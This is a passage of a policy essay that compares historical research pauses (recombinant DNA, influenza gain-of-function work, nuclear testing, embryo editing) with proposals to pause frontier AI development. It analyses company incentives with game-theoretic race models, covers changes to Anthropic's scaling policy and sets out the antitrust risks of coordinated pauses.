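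The guidelines also proved hard to loosen. Fredrickson wrote that NIH could see within six months of their release that they needed revision, but it had no procedure for revising them and could not make even small changes quickly. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* would start an epidemic. A revised version took effect only on 2 January 1979, two and a half years after the original. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and allowed NIH to drop the rules once nobody needed them. Any government that orders a pause on AI development before it understands the danger risks a similar delay in loosening its rules.

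### The Cambridge moratorium

The federal guidelines did not settle the matter in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned of something crawling out of the laboratory "such as a Frankenstein". At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976).

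Accounts differ on when Cambridge's ban on DNA experiments began. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* placed the start in June, but Science for the People, writing within weeks of the vote, gave an exact date in July. The council later extended the ban by three months, which the scientists had already accepted. Records of the Cambridge City Council (1977) show that Vellucci proposed another extension in January. The Economist's *One city's concern* counted a total of seven months of delay, which matches the time from the July vote to the final decision on 7 February 1977.

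The council had also asked for a review board. In a letter, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he did not fill it with biologists (City of Cambridge, 1976). Scientists disagreed about the danger, so he thought it would be extremely difficult to find experts without a settled view. He also thought it was a problem to let people with a stake in the experiments control them. He chose residents instead, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infections.

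The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. A 50-year retrospective in Cambridge Day (2026) compares the board to a jury that heard arguments from both sides. The members concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Amateurs with time, documents and access to both sides had reached a usable decision on a technical dispute without simply siding with the mayor.

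Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban at the February meeting, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It prohibited experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment and set up a committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and its health commissioner could close the facility, whereas NIH could only withdraw funding.

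Even supporters of the ordinance doubted how much one city could do. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who had guided it through the council, said that scientists who could not work in their Cambridge laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Harvard wanted uniform federal standards for a different reason, which was to limit local control. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes the university's intensive lobbying for a clause to that effect in the federal bills.

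Cambridge nevertheless kept its rules and extended them to companies. Councillor Saundra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the clear rules attracted them. The presence of Harvard and MIT must have helped too, but the rules did not keep the industry out. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still requires all users to follow the NIH guidelines.

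### Why scientists complied

Only a few laboratories could do the deferred experiments in 1974. Their leaders knew one another, several had signed the letter, and other researchers asked them for plasmids. Frontier AI is just as concentrated, but its companies are rivals with tens of thousands of employees between them, and none depends on another for materials as biologists then did.

Most of the affected research also relied on NIH money. Even before NIH made compliance a condition of funding, a scientist who defied the moratorium risked annoying both the colleagues who reviewed grant applications and the agency that funded the research. The leading AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who have no common policy on safety and may reward a company that continues development during a pause.

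Participants at Asilomar could say that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. A biologist who waited might lose credit for a discovery but would not lose customers. This is probably the largest difference from AI, where a company that delays a model loses sales immediately. Once biotechnology became a business, Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote stricter rules for companies than it had for universities.

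Scientists also knew from the 1974 letter roughly how long they would have to wait, because a meeting was planned for early the next year. Until then, they could work on everything outside the two deferred types. Anthropic's pretraining delay also has a provisional date. But for AI as a whole, no meeting is planned whose attendees would have the standing to decide when a pause should end.

Scientists have since found no public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research. This could mean that the precautions worked or that the pause was never necessary. The evidence favours the second view, because after the rules were eased, researchers did many more experiments under weaker containment and the feared epidemics still did not come. Fredrickson allowed that people might one day see the affair as "a social aberration", but defended the initial decision to stop. Nobody in 1974 knew how the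 experiments would turn out, and learning how to do them more safely was worth a seven-month delay.

### Who set the agenda?

The most persistent criticism of the 1970s pause on recombinant DNA research was that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided which risks mattered. Scientists wrote the 1974 letter, organised Asilomar and drafted the guidelines. The conference statement covers biological hazards and how to contain them, but not whether the public wanted the technology, who should control it or how someone might use it as a weapon.

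Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists and activists, wanted the public to decide. Its members also distrusted the line between dangerous and harmless experiments. The NIH guidelines required more containment when the foreign DNA came from "higher" organisms, but the group thought nobody had tested that distinction. If it was wrong, people in Cambridge might face more danger from the permitted experiments, which had fewer barriers. The group called for a national moratorium that would include companies and the military and last until the country had democratic procedures for such decisions. That pause would have had no natural end date, and its participants would have been much less willing.

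Fredrickson did open the process somewhat. When the NIH committee finished its draft in December 1975, its chairman was dejected to learn that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. Many scientists resented the idea, but Fredrickson thought a hearing was the only way to calm the dispute. In 1978 the government added more members of the public to the committee. But the main choices about what to study and what to fear had come earlier, and protesters in Cambridge carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation".

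The scientists' caution also had an unexpected side effect. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the rules for companies, recalls that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt. AI companies may face the same reaction. If a company pauses because its model is dangerous, the public has a reason to ask why the company should be the one to decide when the model is safe.

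### Influenza: the researchers' pause and the government's

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Supporters said the work would show which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that a lab accident could start a pandemic, or that publishing the methods would help someone start one on purpose.

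On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced in Nature and Science that they would pause research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals for 60 days. They kept studying strains that emerged in nature. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had already completed the experiments that caused the alarm, and the journals published both papers that spring and summer, so the pause affected only later research.

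The 60-day pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it except in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the work, including the United States. Scientists with US funding had to wait for the government's new review rules, which came out the following month. The researchers had started the pause voluntarily, but they left its end partly to the authorities in the United States, which funded much of the work.

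Several accidents at US government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax, revived the argument. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for a class of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The government also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded them.

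The definition covered more projects than intended. NIH initially halted 21 projects, then made exceptions for ten of them over the next three years. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. It had lasted just over three years, far longer than the researchers' own pause. The affected scientists could not end it themselves, and officials wanted a risk assessment, public meetings and a new policy before they lifted it.

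President Donald Trump took a broader approach in an executive order of 5 May 2025. He directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy, due within 120 days, was ready. He also ordered them to end funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. A researcher who broke the new terms could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. For work without federal funding, Trump could only ask officials to develop a strategy and, where they lacked authority, to propose legislation.

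The US government could act quickly in both cases because it was funding the work. It has much less financial leverage over AI companies, although it is a customer of some. The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the laboratory accidents of 2014 in that both happened inside respected institutions with safety rules. Officials trying to define which AI experiments to forbid may also face the difficulty NIH had, because training that makes a model better at finding software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers.

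### Nuclear testing: a moratorium without inspection

By 1958 radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain made the same offer. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped.

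The three governments had no treaty and no inspectors. Each relied on its own instruments to detect the others' explosions, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume testing after the end of the year, although it would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

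The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing only days after announcing its decision. It set off dozens of explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. A series that size takes long preparation, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April.

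Distant detectors could reveal a nuclear explosion but not the preparations for one. The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, and the harm came from the head start it had gained by preparing undetected. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

He nevertheless agreed to a treaty without inspectors the next year. Negotiations for a complete ban had failed, partly because the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect a significant explosion from afar. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris across borders. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and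 it took effect on 10 October.

The 1963 Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has no end date. A party can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but none has. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, since the signatories moved their tests underground and conducted more of them than before. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

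A pause between AI powers would have the same two problems: a rival that prepares in secret and countries that never joined. It would also be hard to verify, because a training run produces no flash or fallout and uses the same kind of chips as ordinary commercial work. The nuclear powers avoided this problem in 1963 by banning only the tests they could already detect. Whether governments can detect enough AI training to do the same depends on how well they can monitor chips.

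### Heritable genome editing: a norm without an enforcer

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which came into wide use after 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. If a doctor edits an embryo and uses it to start a pregnancy, the child can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015, one group of scientists called in Nature for a voluntary moratorium on editing human reproductive cells, even in research. Another group, which included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, wrote in Science that scientists should for now strongly discourage any attempt to use such editing in patients.

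That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They did not rule out laboratory research, and they set no end date. In 2017 the US National Academies were somewhat more permissive, describing strict conditions under which clinical trials might one day be acceptable. Most readers still took this to mean "not yet", but a scientist looking for permission could find some encouragement in it.

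In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He said he had tried to protect them against HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Some foreign scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but not made them public. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he did but carried no clear criminal penalty.

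Courts and legislators in China then added the legal enforcement that the norm had lacked. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, after finding that they had forged ethical review documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific offence, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In the United States, Congress has included a clause in spending laws since December 2015 that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials involving gene-edited embryos.

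In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries, again including Berg, made another attempt to set a common rule. Writing in Nature, they called for governments to pledge not to allow clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted others and found broad support at home. Asking governments to make the commitment was meant to address the weakness of the 2015 effort, but governments did not adopt the proposal as an international agreement.

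He Jiankui needed only a small team, a cooperative fertility clinic and a few willing couples to create gene-edited babies. A frontier AI model takes far more people, money and equipment, so a lone scientist could not secretly break a pause on pretraining. The difference is smaller if the pause forbids modifying a model that anyone can download. As in He's case, employees or partners of an AI company may learn of a breach long before the public does. He's confidants stayed silent, and peer disapproval alone gave them little reason to speak up.

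### How the halts compare

| Case | Who decided | How it was checked | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Eleven scientists asked, and others agreed | No inspections, though colleagues could read published work | About seven months | The Asilomar meeting |
| First NIH guidelines, 1976 | NIH | University safety committees and NIH grant review | Two and a half years | Looser rules in January 1979 |
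| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | The city council | "Good faith", with a citizens' board reviewing the research | Seven months | A permanent local law |
| Influenza researchers' pause, 2012 | Thirty-nine researchers | No inspections | About a year, slightly longer for US-funded work | The researchers' own announcement and new US rules |
| Influenza funding pause, 2014 | The White House | Agencies reviewed the projects they funded | Just over three years | A federal framework for reviewing experiments |
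| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | President Trump | Funding agencies, through the terms of grants | No fixed date | Meant to end with a replacement policy |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | The US, Soviet and British governments | Each side's own instruments, without inspections | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Nuclear test treaty, 1963 | The same three governments, later joined by many others | Each side's own instruments | Still in force | Has not ended |
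| Restraint on heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists and national academies | Local ethics review, which He's team evaded with forged documents | Over three years before the first known breach | He's breach, after which China made the practice a crime |

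## When would a company keep to a pause its rivals ignore?

Unlike the biologists of 1974, an AI company that pauses may lose customers, staff and a technological lead to a rival that carries on. How long a self-imposed pause lasts therefore depends partly on how much the company could earn by ending it and what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause, without seeing what the other does. Each gets a payoff, in arbitrary units, that covers everything it cares about, including profit and safety. If both pause, each gets 3, because they gain time for safety work and neither falls behind. If both continue, each gets 1. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the company that paused gets 0.

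With these payoffs, a company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the risk of an accident, or the loss of customers' trust, lowers the gain from continuing alone from 4 to 2, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average, while continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so the rival must be more than 50 per cent likely to pause. At 60 per cent, for example, pausing is worth 1.8 and continuing 1.6, while at 40 per cent pausing is worth 1.2 and continuing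 1.4.

In this version of the game, a company may keep to a pause if it trusts its rival to do the same, but not if the rival openly ignores the pause. If the rival is certain to continue, the company still gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing.

A fine for continuing can change that, even with the first payoffs. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Once it exceeds 1, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because 4 minus the penalty is less than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 minus the penalty is less than 0 if the rival continues. A 50 per cent chance of a fine of 3 gives an expected penalty of 1.5, which is enough. If the chance of detection were only 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 10.

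| The company's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, first payoffs | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, with accident risk or lost trust | 2 | 1 |
| Continue, with an expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The company might also lose less by pausing alone than the example assumes. If it had a long lead, or if customers and staff rewarded its caution, pausing alone might be worth 2 instead of 0. It would then be better off pausing even if it knew its rival would continue.

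### What formal models of AI races assume

The condition for pausing in the example is a special case of a rule from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they asked when competing companies would maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. A company is more likely to do so if it trusts its rivals to do the same, gains more from joint restraint, loses less by restraining itself alone, and gains less by exploiting a rival's restraint, and if a race would hurt everyone more.

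Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they regard as the worst case. They also think a single round of the game makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies interact repeatedly, so one that exploits a rival's restraint can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress could remove that deterrent, because one breakthrough might put a company too far ahead for anyone to retaliate. But a company that falls behind can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming second is not so bad, the payoff of 0 for pausing alone is too pessimistic.

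An earlier paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), models the race as a single contest with one winner. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

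If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams and enmity *e* is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are 1, two teams face a 50 per cent risk and five teams an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If everyone's skill is public, the risk with two teams rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leading team knows how close its rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows.

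That result seems to count against openness, but the teams in the model choose once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time. The level of capability that is safe rises at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety.

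In the equilibrium with restraint, a company that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or the rival catches up. A company can therefore gain by pausing while its rival continues, even if no government or promise binds it, as long as it is ahead and believes the danger is real. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

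In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. Gan models three equally matched companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses top human experts. If all three race, each uses half its computing power for capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company cuts that research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. The same limit on all three would reduce it to 6 per cent.

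In a race among three companies, each races because it counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving early. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. For *N* companies, the required reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, it is about 8.3 per cent a month. If a rule bound all three companies, the required reduction would be only 0.25 per cent a month, because no company would gain on another.

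These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75 per cent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chose *κ* to fit. If the catastrophe risk were 25 per cent, a common limit would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The companies in his model also keep the same research share throughout, so none can pause and later resume, and they earn nothing from current customers. His finding that one company's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would achieve is more believable than any single percentage.

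*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what a single company could do with the extra time. It treats the rival only as a deadline, which here allows 12 months of delay. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If it devoted all its computing power to safety research, halving the danger at a given capability would take 2.9 months, about twice as long as Anthropic's planned delay to pretraining. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides much less than Gan assumes, the company gives up its lead for little added safety.

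### Revenue, investors and staff

The leading companies are so close together that even a modest delay can make one of them lose its position. Gan's contest formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Three companies that are level each have a 33 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize. A six-week delay would reduce one company's chance to 31 per cent, and a two-year delay would reduce it to about 8 per cent. This difference may help explain why companies have paused for weeks but not for years.

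Lost revenue starts to matter sooner. A company can go on selling its existing models during a pause in training, but customers may leave when a rival offers something better, and some will not come back. It must also keep paying for chips and data centres that it ordered expecting new models to bring in money. It can use some of that capacity to serve more customers, which reduces the loss but doesn't replace a new product.

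Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 adds to the pressure to end a pause. A listed American company reports its results every quarter, and its shareholders can sell at once if they dislike a delay. Anthropic told investors about its pretraining delay before they bought, so those who object to short pauses had been warned. A pause of a year or more would be harder to keep to, especially if a competitor's sales were growing.

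Staff can press a company to keep a pause or to end it. Some join a company because they trust it on safety and would leave if it broke a promise, as the many signatures on the July statement might suggest. But employees often hold shares, so a long pause could cost them money, and researchers who want to work on the most capable models can move to a rival.

Liability for accidents lowers the payoff to continuing, as in the second version of the game. It works best for harm that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. Askell and colleagues point out that either condition may fail in a catastrophe. Buyers are also poor judges of a model's safety, so they can't easily reward the more careful company. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with safety legislation, but he does not think liability alone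 is enough.

### Directors' duties

Company law gives directors more room to pause than many people think. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, seldom overrule directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The directors of an ordinary company could defend a pause as protecting its long-term value against lawsuits, regulation or a ruined reputation. They would have more trouble if they said they were sacrificing shareholders' interests for the good of the world.

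Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a further defence. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. They may therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety. But the law does not set the weight of each interest, so it permits a pause without requiring one.

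Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic should have paused cannot. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The people most likely to sue are therefore those who would lose money from a pause, although an investor who cared about safety could also buy enough shares to sue.

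### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic tried to bind itself in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set precautions for each level. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

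The commitment was never quite absolute. Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were, so it could try temporary measures before pausing. A footnote in the 2025 text also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable protection. Anthropic is not known to have stopped a training run under the policy before it changed the pledge.

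Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports with outside review. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the reports are due every three to six months, and Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

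Anthropic still makes a weaker promise to delay development. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a sharply critical account, notes that the promise applies only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

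Anthropic's reasons closely match the first version of the game. In its new policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

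Critics agree that competition is intense but do not think it excuses the change. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company is giving up hard commitments and will instead release models when it is satisfied with its own arguments. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some old requirements when they became inconvenient. The competition was also foreseeable. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that disadvantage was growing.

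The new condition makes some sense in the game, because a company with a long lead loses less by pausing alone and so is more likely to keep a promise that applies only when it is ahead. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model behaves in much the same way. But the promise lapses in a close race, which is when the leading team takes the least care in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information. Anthropic's leaders also decide for themselves whether the company is ahead, so they can escape the commitment by judging the lead too small.

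Anthropic paused parts of its training several times later in the year, even though it had dropped the pledge. This suggests that management's willingness mattered more than the written pledge. The pauses are weaker evidence of what the company would do under different managers or in a worse year.

### The race to the top

Amodei disputes the broader claim that competition defeats restraint, arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff, customers and public approval. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

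Thezvi objects that building ever more capable models to influence rivals encourages them to race on capability as well as safety. If even the best safety practices fall far short of what is needed, that is a bad trade. He also doubts that the recruitment story is reliable evidence, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

The record supports Amodei on practices that take little time. Thezvi, a sceptic of Anthropic's strategy with no obvious reason to exaggerate its successes, credits the Responsible Scaling Policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with giving California and New York the idea of putting such frameworks into law. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators.

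A pause is harder to imitate than a safety framework because a company that pauses loses time, which is what the companies are competing over. Rivals copied the idea of a safety framework, but that did not protect Anthropic's own pause commitment from competition. OpenAI's rivals also kept releasing models while it paused. In the game's terms, a race to the top could lower the gain from continuing alone and make companies more confident in one another, but there is no evidence so far that it can do this enough to sustain a long pause.

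Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that thezvi quotes. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he gives no test for when it has reached that point.

### Making a one-company pause credible

A credible pause needs a trigger, published before the company is tempted to ignore it. OpenAI's 2018 charter shows how a vague trigger can fail. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and shared its values. A measurable trigger, such as a specified score on an outside test of a model's hacking ability, would be harder to dispute.

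The company should also be unable to change the trigger just as a model approaches it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, dated between early April and 8 July, all within five months of that version. Some revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes copies with the changes marked. But a rule that a company can rewrite every month offers little reassurance. The company could promise several months' notice before weakening a safeguard and keep the old rule in force until then.

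Outsiders must be able to confirm that the company has stopped. Embedded evaluators could check training records and chip use, although thezvi notes that companies have intellectual property to protect from them. The evaluators need not publish how capable the company's AI systems are. Rivals need to know whether the company is keeping its pause, but they may race harder if they also learn that they are close behind. Separating these two kinds of information may reconcile the different results on openness from models of AI races.

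Someone outside management should be able to order the pause and prevent an early restart. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic says version 3.2 of the policy also lets the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. These are real powers, but choosing directors changes a company slowly, and a review does not stop a training run. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025 that its board's safety committee could halt a model's release. A similar power over training and internal use would do more to protect a pause from commercial pressure.

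Finally, the company should say in advance how the pause will end. A fixed date is easy to check, but it may arrive before the safety work is done. A safety condition avoids that problem if someone outside management decides whether the company has met it. The company could also state which actions by a rival would release it from the pause, and require outside confirmation that they had happened. This limits how much the company can lose by pausing alone, so it is more likely to accept the pause, but its promise to keep pausing then depends on what its rivals do.

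## Can rival companies agree to pause together?

A company that would pause only if its rivals did the same needs an agreement with them. The companies must choose an event that starts the pause and a common way to measure whether it has happened. Each must be able to see whether the others have stopped and know what happens to any that haven't. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an Anthropic essay from that summer that set similar conditions. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, and wanted companies in several countries to take part. It also wanted them to settle in advance what would end the pause and who would judge disputes.

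In his September plan, Amodei called this kind of agreement "democratic coordination". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the companies could limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a given success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before developing it further or releasing it.

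### An early design and what has changed

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers in AI governance, published a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
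4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme has a clear trigger and a clear end, and it stops only the work that looks dangerous. But the companies would have to agree on which models count as similar, and each would have a reason to argue that its own models were different. A developer might also test less thoroughly if failing a test would stop its work.

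Some of what the scheme needs now exists. The leading companies have published capability thresholds, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can stop training for weeks. But a pause that began after a failed test would have come too late to prevent the 2026 Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test and involved a model never meant for release. An updated scheme would need to cover training and internal use, and treat the tests themselves as dangerous.

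Participation is also a problem, since OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the calls for a slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

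In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court must first find that an agreement exists, and a company that pauses by itself has not made one, even if it hopes others will follow.

The court then decides which standard to apply. It judges most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Some kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, are usually illegal "per se", so the companies lose without a chance to justify them. Felstead points out that rivals who agree to pause are promising one another not to build or sell new models, which a court could treat as a limit on output.

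The penalties for breaking antitrust law are severe. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison. A company's lawyers may advise against even a pause they think a court would probably allow, because the case could take years.

The legal risk varies between the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

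| Version | Why a developer pauses | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other companies | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every company's models | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
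| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

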